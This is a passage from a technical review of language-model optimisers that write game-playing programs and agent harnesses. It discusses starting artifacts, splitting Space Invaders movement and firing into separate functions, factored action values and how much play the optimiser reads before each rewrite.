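On TBLite, changing the starting harness moved the result by up to 7 tasks. Changing how much of each record the optimiser read moved it by up to 6, and changing how many records it read at once moved it by up to 5. Nie and colleagues conclude that the process is most sensitive to the starting artifact.

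Each harness attempted each task only once, so the ranking depends on a single task. The gap between 12 and 5 is more reliable. It would be almost three standard errors if the tasks were independent trials, although it compares the best and worst of three harnesses. The gap also shrinks on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Mini-SWE-Agent solved one more task than the single file.

In the same study, Nie and colleagues optimised a single-file harness and a four-module one, each under nine combinations of settings. Across all nine, the single-file harnesses solved 71 of 135 TBLite tasks and the modular ones solved 73. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the totals were 32 and 31. Dividing the code into modules made almost no difference on average. One possible reason is that the optimiser could edit every file in both versions, so neither structure strictly limited it the way the Atari agents' structure does.

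One experiment rearranged the same material in the starting artifact, and the other replaced whole programs. Neither removed information step by step, so they show that the starting point can matter, but not whether a designer does better by writing more or by writing less.

### Specifying a procedure instead of a program

Much looser designs can also work. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5.4 to write programs for 57 Atari games. Weng had first asked Codex only for a strategy that solves Breakout, and the result was mediocre. The low score was also hard to interpret, because the fault could have been in the action codes, the object detection, the evaluation or the strategy itself.

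Weng then specified how Codex should work rather than what the program should look like. Codex had to test the controls, write code to detect objects, write a policy, play full games, log every trial, look for the causes of failure and revise. It received the same general template for every game and no further help from a human. Codex ran three searches per game with each of two kinds of input, the screen image and the console's memory, for a total of 342 searches across 57 games.

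The template also imposed several rules:

- Codex could not train a neural network.
- It could not read the game's source code, its tests or any hidden state. In the screen-image searches, it could not use the console's memory either.
- All play counted towards a limit of 20 million frames, including play used only to test the controls.
- Codex could not stop early just because the score had levelled off.
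- After each new best score, it had to simplify the program and check that the score had not dropped.

The table compares the median scores with those of two public implementations of PPO. The scores are normalised as before, except that a human gets 1 instead of 100.

| Point of comparison | Codex, screen image | Codex, console memory | PPO, OpenAI Baselines | PPO, CleanRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
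| About 1 million steps | 0.32 | 0.26 | lower | lower |
| About 10 million steps | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Codex was well ahead early on, but PPO had caught up by 10 million steps. At the end of the searches, Codex had a median of 0.83 using whichever input worked better in each game, compared with 0.80 and 0.98 for the two versions of PPO. The Codex median rises to 1.18 if we take the best single search for each game, but picking the luckiest of six attempts inflates that figure. As Weng points out, the comparison is also based only on steps of play and doesn't include the computing needed to run Codex.

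Results varied widely between games, which the medians don't show. Codex did relatively well in Asterix, Bowling and Tennis, while PPO was far stronger in Atlantis, Video Pinball and Road Runner. In Montezuma's Revenge, the best search produced little more than a fixed sequence of moves.

These results show that an optimiser can do without a function structure written by the designer, but not that leaving it out helps. Weng's median is higher than the 44 out of 100 that Nie and colleagues obtained over eight games, but Weng also used a newer model, far more play and a coding agent that could run its own experiments. Fixed structures may still have a drawback. Weng's Breakout program, which reached the maximum of 864 points, counts the steps since it last scored and changes its aim when the count gets too high. The stateless agents of Nie and colleagues could not have used that rule.

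An open structure also has drawbacks. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote programs that play games from screenshots, with no prescribed division into functions. Each run allowed up to eight one-minute attempts at the game. One run, whose task was to eat six apples in Snake, began with a program that tracked the snake's head by its movement in pixels. After four attempts and several small repairs, the program had eaten at most two apples in a game. The model then read another run's code, which treated the screen as a grid and planned a path to the apple. It adopted this approach, and its program ate all six apples on the next attempt. If the designer had specified a function that returns the snake's position on a grid, the model probably wouldn't have needed the first four attempts.

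Qiu and colleagues also tested leaving out recorded play. On 31 tasks with four runs each, they started the model with either up to a minute of recorded play or only the first screenshot. Average progress towards the goal was 32.30% with the recording and 32.26% without it. The model also used more attempts without the recording (5.98 compared with 5.50) and reached the goal in 11% of runs rather than 15%. A designer can apparently leave out recorded play with little effect on results if the optimiser can soon collect its own, but the same may not hold for facts that are hard to learn from play.

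### Does the model already know the games?

Even when the starting program is blank, the optimiser can use what it learned about the game in training. Researchers have used Atari games as a test for more than a decade, so a language model's training text very probably contains the games' rules, strategies for playing them and code written for them. Weng's ban on reading source code kept Codex from opening the files during a search, but it could not remove what GPT-5.4 had learned in training. Some strategies that the optimiser appears to discover may therefore come from its training text.

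Recall can't explain everything, because a model that only remembered good programs would have scored well from the start. In Weng's searches, the median rose from 0.32 to 0.81 between 1 million and 10 million steps, and one of Ahmed and colleagues' early Pong controllers lost before the model revised it. A more plausible objection is that training supplies the main idea, such as predicting where the ball will land, and play supplies the details. Such an optimiser could do much worse in a game where its training supplied no suitable idea.

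A fair test needs a game whose rules, not just its graphics, are absent from the model's training text. *From Code to Play* tested 11 language models on writing programs to play miniature versions of five Atari games on a 10-by-10 grid. Every search produced a working program that scored points. The games look unfamiliar, but they keep the original mechanics and the prompt explained the rules, so a model that knows how to play Breakout could apply that knowledge directly.

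To find out what an optimiser can discover, the designer must also withhold the rules. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) gives the model the rules, so it tests whether the model can apply them, but its games would also suit a test of discovery. The main test uses 20 unpublished families of puzzle games, each with 6 to 12 levels, and the paper reports these results separately from those for 25 public games that the models may know. It also varies the layout and colours of each private game while keeping the mechanics the same, which helps to reveal programs that depend on appearance.

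New levels of a known game are a weaker safeguard. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) examines programs for Overcooked V2, a cooking game in which players must cooperate without having practised together. The researchers asked the models what they knew about the game, then added two new kitchen layouts. The programs still worked well together in the new kitchens, which is evidence that the models had not simply memorised layouts. The models could still draw on general knowledge of Overcooked, and the researchers did not try to measure exactly how much the models' training contributed.

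Other recent studies start from a blank program but use famous games. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, gave coding agents a description of a game, its raw controls and an empty policy file, then scored frozen versions of their programs on game instances not used in development. The agents wrote StarCraft II programs that beat every non-cheating built-in opponent, and the newest also beat the strongest cheating one. Scoring on unseen instances guards against a program that has memorised one map, but not against a model trained on a great deal of text about StarCraft. The 34 games used by Qiu and colleagues have the same weakness, since they include Snake, 2048 and Minesweeper.

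*Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (Gumin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair test. The researchers built 14 games and required every policy to be written in a small programming language they designed for the purpose, so Codex could not reuse a remembered Python program. The test is still imperfect because Codex received a description of each game, and the researchers acknowledge that individual behaviours such as chasing, dodging and playing football are not new.

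The study also compares ways of dividing a program between what is written in advance and what is left blank. In the first, Codex, running GPT-5.5, had 20 minutes per game to write complete programs. The second was a search that used no language model and tested short programs one after another on a laptop. In the third, called agentic sketching, Codex wrote most of a program but left one hole, where the search tried every expression up to a certain size. Scores are relative to those of the search alone.

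| Method | Average score | Programs tested per game |
|---|---|---|
| Codex alone | 0.76 | 539 |
| Search alone | 1.00 | 1,990,000 |
| Codex writes a program with a hole, search fills it | 1.23 | 171,000 |

Codex did worst when it had to write everything. In one game, a mouse can press a button to make cheese appear. The search found a strategy that Codex missed, in which the mouse keeps pressing the button until the map is full of cheese and only then starts collecting. When the researchers showed Codex solutions like this one and asked why it had not found them, its answers usually cited too narrow a view of the task, though a model's account of its own failures is weak evidence. The time limit and the unfamiliar language may also have hurt its performance.

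The combined method did best with an almost complete program, and further restrictions on the search helped. Codex could rule out expressions that would be pointless in a particular gap, such as checking a condition that the surrounding code had already checked. Removing this ability lowered scores in 8 of the 14 games and left the other 6 unchanged. A small gap worked well here because the search could test thousands of ways to fill it. A language model that gets only 20 or 30 rewrites, as in the Atari experiments of Nie and colleagues, can't make up for a badly placed gap by testing so many options. Its designer therefore has more reason to write down known facts, such as the position of a wall.

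## What changes when movement and firing are decided by separate functions?

A designer decides how much of each function to leave blank, and also where one function ends and the next begins. In the Pong and Breakout agents, one function predicts where the ball will go, and a later one moves the paddle there. Space Invaders has no such order, because the player moves and shoots at the same time. Kuang and colleagues used separate functions for movement and firing. So did Nie and colleagues, who explain that the game requires attack and defence at once.

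### The Space Invaders agent before and after

At each step, `decide_shoot` returns yes or no, and `decide_movement` returns left, right or stay. Both functions read the full list of objects on the screen, but neither receives the other's answer. A third function, `combine_actions`, turns the two answers into one of six action codes:

| | Hold fire | Fire |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 1 |
| Right | 2 | 4 |
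| Left | 3 | 5 |

The starting agent of Kuang and colleagues moved at random, but it fired only when an alien was within 5 pixels horizontally and had a $y$ above 60, which excludes aliens near the top of the screen. This left movement more under-specified than firing, so the optimiser had to find a way of moving but only had to adjust the existing firing rule.

The best agent chooses its movement as follows:

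1. If an alien's bullet is within 10 pixels horizontally and less than 30 pixels above the cannon, move away from it.
2. Otherwise, count the alien bullets on each side and move towards the side with fewer.
3. If the bullet counts are equal, count the aliens and move towards the side with more.
4. Within 10 pixels of the edge of the screen, turn back.
5. On a tenth of steps, ignore all this and move at random.

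The bullet count includes every alien bullet on the screen, however far away. Suppose the cannon is at $x = 80$, the only bullet is at $x = 20$, and five of the six remaining aliens are on the left. The bullet doesn't threaten the cannon, but the rule moves the cannon right, away from most of the aliens.

The documentation contained advice for the agent: dodge bullets, avoid the edges, head for areas with more aliens, and get underneath aliens to shoot them. The finished function has code for all of this except getting underneath a particular alien, the advice that ties movement most closely to firing.

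The new firing rule finds the horizontally nearest alien and fires if that alien is less than 15 pixels away horizontally and its $y$ is above 30. The window in which the cannon may fire grew from 9 whole-pixel positions to 29. The optimiser could also have rewritten `combine_actions`, but left it unchanged.

Nie and colleagues started with a coin toss for firing, and their optimiser arrived at a rule with a 5-pixel tolerance and a height limit of 60. Kuang and colleagues started with the same rule and identically worded code comments, possibly because an earlier optimisation run produced their starting code. If so, a language model had already done part of the work on firing before the 20 recorded cycles began.

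### Is it wise to fire more freely?

Kuang and colleagues report one score for the new movement and firing together, so the effect of the wider tolerance alone is unknown. What follows is therefore inference from the rules of the game.

With only one bullet allowed in flight, a miss costs time, but so does waiting for a better shot. If a shot hits with probability $p$, the agent waits $w$ steps on average before firing, and the bullet then spends $T$ steps in flight, the agent scores

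$$\frac{p}{w + T}$$

hits per step. Suppose $T$ is 20, the wide rule never waits and hits half the time, and the narrow rule hits nine times in ten. The wide rule scores $0.5/20 = 0.025$ hits per step. The narrow rule scores $0.9/(w + 20)$, which is worse once the average wait exceeds 16 steps.

Early in the game, the aliens are probably close enough together that a cannon below them is almost always within 15 pixels of one. The wide rule then amounts to firing whenever possible, and a bullet that misses one alien may hit its neighbour. When only a few aliens remain, a shot at one 14 pixels away will usually miss unless the alien is moving into its path. A tolerance that shrank as the number of aliens fell might do better than either fixed number.

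The documentation also advised the agent to consider the aliens' movement when shooting, but neither finished program uses their velocity or checks for shields. When the movement function puts the cannon under a shield, the firing function keeps firing into it.

### When separate choices are safe

Let $Q(s, m, f)$ be the expected return if the agent makes movement $m$ and firing choice $f$ in state $s$, and then follows its policy. Separate choices are safe when this value is a sum of two parts:

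$$Q(s, m, f) = Q_1(s, m) + Q_2(s, f).$$

The highest total then comes from the movement with the highest $Q_1$ and the firing choice with the highest $Q_2$. Neither choice affects which option is best for the other.

The following payoffs are made up to show how this can fail:

| | Hold fire | Fire |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Move | 4 | 1 |

Suppose the optimiser tunes each function as if the other did nothing. Moving without firing earns 4, firing without moving earns 10, and doing neither earns 0, so the optimiser sets one function to move and the other to fire. But doing both earns only 1, less than firing alone. If the values of the two actions added, doing both would earn $4 + 10 = 14$. The difference, $1 - 14 = -13$, measures how strongly the two choices interact.

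When an optimiser tunes the functions one at a time, the result can depend on which it tunes first. If it starts from stay and hold and improves the firing first, it reaches stay and fire, worth 10, and moving would then lower the payoff to 1. If it improves the movement first, it reaches move and hold, worth 4. From there, firing lowers the payoff to 1 and staying lowers it to 0, so the optimiser is stuck at a local optimum. OptoPrime can escape by rewriting both functions in one cycle, provided the language model works out that both have to change.

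Separate functions can still choose the best pair of actions. Both read the same observation, so any rule that assigns one movement and one firing choice to each observation can be written as two functions. This may not work for a rule that involves chance. An agent that tosses a single coin to choose between "stay and fire" and "move and hold" earns 7 on average. If the functions use separate coin tosses, all four combinations are equally likely and the average falls to 3.75.

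### Adding up values learned from data

Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, examined what happens when a learner treats $Q$ as a sum even though it may not be one. In their problems, an action is a combination of treatments, and the learner has only a limited set of past records. They proved that the sum is exact under three conditions:

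- The state divides into separate summaries, each of which changes only in response to its own part of the action.
- The reward is a sum of rewards for the separate parts.
- The policy chooses each part of the action from that part's summary alone.

Space Invaders does not appear to meet these conditions, because whether a bullet scores depends on where the cannon was when it fired. But Tang and colleagues also showed that none of the conditions is strictly necessary, and that a learner with wrong values can still choose the right action. The payoff example illustrates this. If the learner has seen all four combinations equally often, the sum that fits them best gives these values:

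| | Hold fire | Fire |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 3.25 | 6.75 |
| Move | 0.75 | 4.25 |

Every value is off by 3.25, but stay-and-fire still ranks highest, partly by luck. If move-and-hold earned 9 and move-and-fire earned 8, the same method would choose move-and-fire, which earns 8 instead of 10.

Missing data can cause a worse error. A learner that has never seen the cannon move and fire together would fit the other three payoffs perfectly and predict 14 for the missing one. It would then choose to move and fire together, which earns only 1. An agent that is still playing would soon discover the mistake, but one that learns only from old records would not. Tang and colleagues therefore advise against the method when the effect of a combination opposes the effects of its parts, as with two drugs that each raise blood pressure but lower it together.

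*Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) applies the same kind of sum to 1,870 combinations of ventilator settings, but lets the learner choose only combinations that occur in the records. In the payoff example, this restriction would exclude the untried pair and leave "stay and fire" as the best choice.

A learner that adds up values needs less data. Tang and colleagues tested this in a simulator of patients with sepsis, with three treatments that a doctor could give or withhold. Two of the treatments affect blood pressure, so the conditions for an exact sum did not fully hold. With records of fewer than 5,000 randomly treated patients, the sum consistently led to better policies than learning a separate value for each of the eight combinations. With more records, the separate values caught up and eventually did better, because more data reduces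 random error but not the error built into the sum.

Representing action values as a sum of movement and firing terms saves little in Space Invaders. By the formula of Tang and colleagues, the sum needs 4 independent numbers per state, while a separate value for each action needs 6. For the full Atari joystick, the sum needs 6 instead of 18.

### Splitting the reward instead of the action

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed splitting the agent by reward instead of by type of action. Each part, or subagent, estimates the value of every possible action for its own reward. A central arbitrator adds up the estimates and picks the action with the highest total. In Space Invaders, one subagent might estimate the points from aliens and another the penalty for lost lives, and both would assign a value to all six actions.

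The result depends on how the subagents learn. After a step with reward $r_i$, subagent $i$ moves its estimate towards one of these targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s', a'_{\text{next}}).$$

Q-learning uses the next action that would be best for the subagent's own reward, while Sarsa uses $a'_{\text{next}}$, the action the arbitrator actually picks. Russell and Zimdars found that subagents lead to the best overall policy when they use Sarsa, but not when they use Q-learning.

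In an invented example, the cannon can stay sheltered and safely earn 4 points, or move to an exposed position. There it can shoot, which is worth 10 to the points subagent and −12 to the survival subagent, or hide, which is worth 0 to both. With Q-learning and no discounting, the points subagent values the exposed position at 10, assuming the agent will shoot, while the survival subagent values it at 0, assuming the agent will hide. The total of 10 is higher than the 4 for staying sheltered, so the cannon moves. In the exposed position, shooting totals −2 and hiding totals 0, so the cannon hides and earns nothing.

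With Sarsa, both subagents learn from the hiding that actually follows, so they value the exposed position at 0 and the agent stays sheltered. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the separately learned estimates as "selfish", and *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the term "illusion of control". The optimiser in the payoff example tuned each function as if the other did nothing, while each subagent here learns as if it had sole control of the agent, and either assumption gives the wrong value for the joint choice.

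The functions in the Space Invaders program pass on choices without values, which Russell and Zimdars consider inferior to passing on values. In the payoff example, `combine_actions` would receive "move" and "fire", but not their values of 4 and 10. It does not receive the observation either, so the optimiser could write only a fixed rule there, such as "stay still when firing". That rule would be right in the example but wrong whenever the cannon has to dodge.

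### Factored actions in Atari networks

Sharma, Ramesh and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Factor Policies and Action-Value Functions*, divided the Atari joystick into horizontal movement, vertical movement and firing. A shared neural network reads the screen and gives each option in each part a score, and the score of an action is the sum over its parts. When the agent moves up and left while firing, it therefore also learns something about every other action that includes up, left or fire. For a policy network, adding the scores has the same effect as choosing each part independently:

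$$\pi(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{horizontal}}(a_h \mid s) \times \pi_{\text{vertical}}(a_v \mid s) \times \pi_{\text{fire}}(a_f \mid s).$$

The researchers added this to the learning methods A3C, which trains a policy network, and AQL, which estimates action values. The table shows some of their scores, each averaged over three runs.

| Game | A3C | A3C, factored | AQL | AQL, factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
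| Space Invaders | 1,716 | 2,057 | – | – |
| Seaquest | 2,805 | 8,160 | 4,141 | 4,258 |
| Frostbite | 559 | 1,301 | 2,070 | 1,656 |
| Star Gunner | 35,725 | 10,357 | 36,265 | 37,314 |

Factoring raised the Space Invaders score by 20%. Going by the printed scores, it improved A3C in 9 of 14 games and AQL in 10 of 13 (Sharma and colleagues count 9 for AQL). Every game in which it lowered one method's score was a game in which it raised the other's, so strong interaction between movement and firing can't be the only cause of the losses. The learning method matters too, and with only three runs each, chance may also have affected the scores. The Space Invaders result is the most direct evidence available on splitting the controls in that game, but it rests on one learning method and is weak evidence about programs written by a language model.

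How much the parts share also matters. *Action Branching Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tavakoli, Pardo and Kormushev, 2017) tested a similar design on simulated robots rather than Atari games. Its network had a shared part that processed the state, followed by a separate branch for each dimension of the action. This design could handle a task with about $6.5 \times 10^{25}$ possible action combinations. When each dimension had its own separate network instead, performance fell quickly as the number of dimensions grew. The functions of the Space Invaders program share no code for interpreting the screen, but one language model rewrites them all and can coordinate them when it does.

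A learner can also keep the sum and add a correction for interactions. Tavakoli, Fatemi and Kormushev (2020), in *Learning to Represent Action Values as a Hypergraph on the Action Vertices*, did this for Atari. For movement and firing alone, their method would give

$$Q(s, m, f) = Q_1(s, m) + Q_2(s, f) + Q_{12}(s, m, f).$$

In the payoff example, $Q_1$ is 4 for moving, $Q_2$ is 10 for firing, and $Q_{12}$ is −13 for doing both, which gives the correct total of 1. $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ learn the value of a movement or firing choice from every action that includes it, while the correction, $Q_{12}$, learns about each combination only from that combination. The learner can therefore generalise early and correct its estimates for specific combinations later.

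The network has one term each for horizontal movement, vertical movement and firing, one for each pair of these, and one for all three together. It outperformed an ordinary DQN of about the same size on most of 29 Atari games. The test included only games that use all 18 joystick actions, which leaves out Space Invaders.

Later work has kept branches for problems with far more combinations. In *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026), each local branch of a network has 49 options, a global branch has 41, and each branch picks its own highest-valued option. With two local branches, such a network estimates 139 values instead of one for each of 98,441 combinations. However, the options picked separately may not form the best combination. *An Advantage-based Optimization Method for Reinforcement Learning in Large Action Space* (2024) criticises branching for this reason and adjusts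 each branch's values against a baseline to introduce some interaction between branches.

### What a split does for a program

A language model doesn't learn a table of values, so the savings for neural networks don't apply directly, but it may still have less to search. With ten candidate versions each of the movement and firing functions, testing the functions separately takes 20 trials, while testing every pair takes 100. Testing them separately is guaranteed to find the best pair only if the functions don't interact.

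The clearest benefit of separate functions is that people and language models can read the resulting code. Someone who wants to know when the agent fires can find the 15-pixel tolerance without reading the dodging rules. The record of play also shows what each function returned. If an alien is directly overhead, the gun is free and `decide_shoot` returns "no", the firing rule is at fault. Other failures are ambiguous. If the agent fires at an alien 12 pixels away and misses, it may have fired too soon, or the movement function may have failed to line up the shot.

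Estimating each component of a reward separately can make an agent's faults easier to find. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) gives examples in which this helped developers diagnose and fix an agent. But the method requires a reward with several components, and the Space Invaders score only counts hits. The agent loses no points when it loses a life, though it misses any it might have scored later.

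Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, apply a related idea to training language models as agents. They divide the reward for an attempt among a fixed list of subtasks, whereas the usual method gives the whole attempt a single score. The credit for each subtask is concentrated around the step where it mattered, according to a written review of the attempt. Aiming and dodging could be subtasks in this scheme, even if a single function controlled both.

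Measuring one function alone can also mislead the designer. In the earlier firing illustration, suppose the narrow rule waits 25 steps for each shot. It still hits 90% of the time, compared with 50% for the wide rule, so a designer who judged `decide_shoot` by accuracy would prefer it. But it scores only $0.9/45 = 0.02$ hits per step, compared with 0.025 for the wide rule. Similarly, a movement function can keep the cannon alive longer by moving it away from the aliens, but then the cannon has nothing to shoot at.

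### The missing experiment

Neither Kuang and colleagues nor Nie and colleagues compared Space Invaders agents that decide movement and firing in separate functions with agents that decide both in one. Nie and colleagues did compare one-function programs with many-function programs, but those programs did not play games.

A first test would need no optimisation at all, since Kuang and colleagues print both the starting code and the finished code. A researcher could combine the old and new movement functions with the old and new firing functions, and have each of the four programs play a hundred games. If $S$ is the average score, with movement listed first, the interaction between the two changes is

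$$S_{\text{new, new}} - S_{\text{new, old}} - S_{\text{old, new}} + S_{\text{old, old}}.$$

A clearly negative result would mean each change makes the other less effective. The comparison would also show whether the wider firing tolerance helps, because the program with new movement and old firing might outscore the finished agent.

Testing the effect of the split itself would require new optimisation runs from at least two starting programs, one with the present three functions and one with a single function that returns one of the six actions. Both programs would need the same documentation and the same behaviour at the start, and the runs would need the same language model, number of rewrites and amount of recorded play. A useful third version would keep the functions separate but pass the firing decision to the movement function. In the payoff example, a movement function that received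 the decision to fire would keep the agent still, and the agent would earn 10.

The test would need many runs because scores vary so much. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting a difference $\delta$ between two versions takes about $16\sigma^2/\delta^2$ runs of each, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. If $\sigma$ were 400 points, detecting a difference of 300 would take about 29 runs per version. With five runs per version, the number Nie and colleagues used for each game and condition, the test would reliably detect only differences of about 700 points or more, which is over half the finished agent's score of 1,200. Recording shots, hits and lost lives in each run would help explain any difference, because it would distinguish a split agent that fires more and hits less from one that dodges well but never lines up a shot.

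## How much of the game should the optimiser see before each change?

An optimiser can fix only the mistakes whose effects appear in its record of play, and in many games those effects appear late. Suppose the cannon in Space Invaders moves to the left edge of the screen, where no bullets are falling, and shoots an alien. Two hundred steps later, bullets come down beside it, it has no room to dodge, and it loses a life. An optimiser that reads only the first 25 steps finds a safe shot that scored points, so it will probably keep the rule that sent the cannon to the edge.

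Credit assignment is the task of working out which earlier actions caused a later gain or loss. The credit horizon is the number of steps of play that the optimiser sees before it makes a change. A short horizon can hide gains as well as losses. In Space Invaders, the points arrive when the bullet hits, so a one-step record of a good shot shows a reward of 0.

A longer record shows more of the consequences of the agent's actions, but it makes causes harder to find. If the ball gets past the paddle at the end of a 400-step record of Pong, any of the 400 actions might have caused the miss.

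### Discounting and the effective horizon

Discounting reduces the weight of later rewards gradually. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 200 steps away counts for $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$ of an immediate one. With $\gamma = 0.999$, it counts for 0.82. A credit horizon instead counts every reward inside the record in full and ignores any that come later. Nie and colleagues compare this to a common shortcut in training recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, where the gradient calculation stops after a fixed number of steps.

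Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, asked how far ahead a learner has to look. They started from a simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy, or GORP, which chooses each action as follows:

1. List every possible sequence of the next $k$ actions.
2. Try each sequence $m$ times, playing at random from there to the end of the game.
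3. Average the final scores for each sequence, and take the first action of the best one.

With $A$ actions and a game of $T$ steps, this takes $T^2 A^k m$ steps of play. Since $m = A^{\log_A m}$, the total is $T^2 A^H$, where

$$H = \min_k \left(k + \log_A m_k\right)$$

and $m_k$ is the smallest number of random games that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the best policy. Laidlaw and colleagues call $H$ the effective horizon. If a game has three actions and GORP succeeds with $k = 1$ and $m = 81$, then $H = 1 + 4 = 5$, however long the game is.

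The effective horizon therefore differs from the credit horizon. GORP tries every action sequence for only $k$ steps, but it counts rewards until the end of the game. An older measure, the effective planning window, ignores rewards after the window and so is closer to a credit horizon. Three artificial games show the difference.

| How the game pays | Effective horizon | Planning window |
|---|---|---|
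| 1 point for one exact sequence of $T$ actions, otherwise nothing | about $T$ | $T$ |
| 1 point immediately for each correct action | small | 1 |
| The same points, all paid at the end | small | $T$ |

The last game is easy for GORP because a correct first action raises the average final score by at least a point, even if the remaining actions are random. A learner that stops observing the game before it ends sees no reward.

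To test the effective horizon, Laidlaw and colleagues worked out every reachable state of 155 short, deterministic games, including versions of many Atari games. In about two-thirds of them, the action that scored best when followed by random play also scored best when followed by perfect play. Among games that PPO solved, the effective horizon was a better predictor of how much play PPO needed than the planning window was, with a rank correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.69. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the idea to games with chance.

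The measure does not account for reusing a skill across a game, which matters for programs. In a 15-second version of Pong, GORP needed more than 80 million steps of play, while PPO and DQN needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the PPO and DQN networks learned to hit the ball once and reused the skill in every rally, whereas GORP learns each step of the game separately. A program also applies the same rule at every step, so an optimiser can use a record of one rally to improve the program's play in all the others.

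### One step or a longer record in eight games

Nie and colleagues tested the credit horizon directly, with five trials per game in each of two conditions. Before each rewrite of the program, the optimiser read either a single observation, action and reward or a longer record. Both conditions used the same starting program and the same number of rewrites.

| Game | Longer record (steps) | Rewrites | Total steps seen, one-step | Total steps seen, longer | Better result |
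|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 400 | 20 | 20 | 8,000 | longer |
| Breakout | 300 | 30 | 30 | 9,000 | longer |
| Space Invaders | 25 | 20 | 20 | 500 | longer |
| Asterix | 100 | 30 | 30 | 3,000 | longer |
| Freeway | 100 | 30 | 30 | 3,000 | one-step |
| Enduro | 100 | 30 | 30 | 3,000 | one-step |
| Q\*bert | 100 | 30 | 30 | 3,000 | one-step |
| Seaquest | 100 | 30 | 30 | 3,000 | one-step |

The two optimisers had the same number of calls to the language model but saw very different amounts of play. In Pong, one saw 20 steps and the other 8,000. Longer records may have worked better because they connected actions to their consequences, or only because they contained more examples. A third condition could separate these explanations by giving the optimiser 400 single steps of Pong from unrelated moments.

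The one-step victories are harder to explain. A step in these experiments lasts four frames, so 30 steps cover two seconds of play, which is too short to learn much about Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. The optimiser probably relied mostly on the documentation and the model's prior knowledge of the game, and the longer records may have prompted rewrites that made a decent program worse.

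Nie and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that Freeway can benefit from more frequent updates. The one-step optimiser made its updates closer together in game time, but it made no more of them than the other optimiser did. They also suggest, again without a test, that longer records help in Space Invaders because shooting and moving have delayed consequences. The longer record there covered only 1.7 seconds, which is enough to show a bullet approaching but far too short to include the life lost 200 steps later.

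Some of these results may also be due to chance. If the credit horizon made no difference, an even split would be the most likely result, with a probability of 27%. Nie and colleagues scored five of the eight games over a single evaluation episode, and at one point they say only that short-term feedback worked "comparably well" in four games. The experiment is good evidence that an optimiser can write a useful program from much less than a full game, but weaker evidence about which games need a long record.

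The effective horizon does not clearly predict the winners either. For the first 35 seconds of play, Laidlaw and colleagues give upper bounds of 9.1 for Freeway, 28.1 for Pong and 48.5 for Breakout. That fits the results, since Freeway is the only one of these three games in which one-step updates won. The pattern disappears over the first five seconds, for which they analysed seven of the eight games. The bounds are then 3.0 to 4.1 for the three games in which longer records won, and 1.2, 4.3, 5 and 10 for the four in which one-step updates won. The bounds are only roughly comparable between games because they are exponents applied to the number of actions, which varies.

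The planning window alone would wrongly predict that Freeway needs a longer record than Pong. In the 35-second versions, a planner that ignores rewards beyond its window has to look 33 seconds ahead in Freeway but only 12.5 seconds ahead in Pong. Both measures describe a learner that knows nothing about the game, but a language model that has read about Freeway already knows to head for the other side of the road.

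### What a longer record costs

To fit the record into the text that the language model could read, Kuang and colleagues capped it at 300 steps for Breakout and 15 for Space Invaders, compared with 400 for Pong. Early choices may matter most in Space Invaders, but its record was the shortest because each step lists far more objects.

Nie and colleagues studied this trade-off outside games, in the experiments where a language model rewrote the harness of an agent that works in a computer terminal. If the optimiser reads up to $L$ steps from each of $B$ attempts, the length of its input is approximately

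$$C \approx c_{\text{code}} + B\,(c_{\text{task}} + c_{\text{step}} L),$$

where the three costs are the text needed for the program, for each task description and for each step. With a fixed limit $C$, reading more steps per attempt means reading fewer attempts.

The optimiser read 10%, 50% or 100% of each record. Across six combinations of harness and batch size, the finished harnesses solved 48, 54 and 42 of 90 tasks on TBLite, the benchmark used for training, and 20, 23 and 20 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Reading half of each record gave the best results on both benchmarks, but the largest gap, 12 tasks out of 90, is less than two standard errors if we treat the tasks as independent trials.

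A second set of experiments fixed the input length and tried three ways of dividing it between the number of attempts and the number of steps shown from each. The option with the most steps per attempt came first in 2 of 10 cases, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Showing the optimiser as much of each attempt as possible is therefore not a safe default, at least when it leaves room for fewer attempts.

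### Scoring more play than the optimiser reads

An optimiser doesn't have to read all the play that counts towards its feedback. In Kuang and colleagues' test on Pong, the best agent scored 7 when the feedback came only from the recorded stretch, and 21 when it came from a separate, longer evaluation game of 4,000 steps.

A short stretch of play is a noisy measure of skill. Suppose 400 steps contain four points, and the agent wins 60% of all points. It would win a full game by about 21 to 14. Yet it would win all four points in $0.6^4 \approx 13\%$ of short records, scoring the same as a perfect agent. Over 20 short records, the chance of at least one perfect score is about 94%. An optimiser that judged its programs by these scores could easily settle on a mediocre one.

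Short records can also come from an unrepresentative part of the game. Kuang and colleagues point out that the recorded stretches of Breakout mostly involve the lower bricks, while a full game includes the upper bricks, which speed up the ball. An agent can therefore do well in every record and still fail later in the game.

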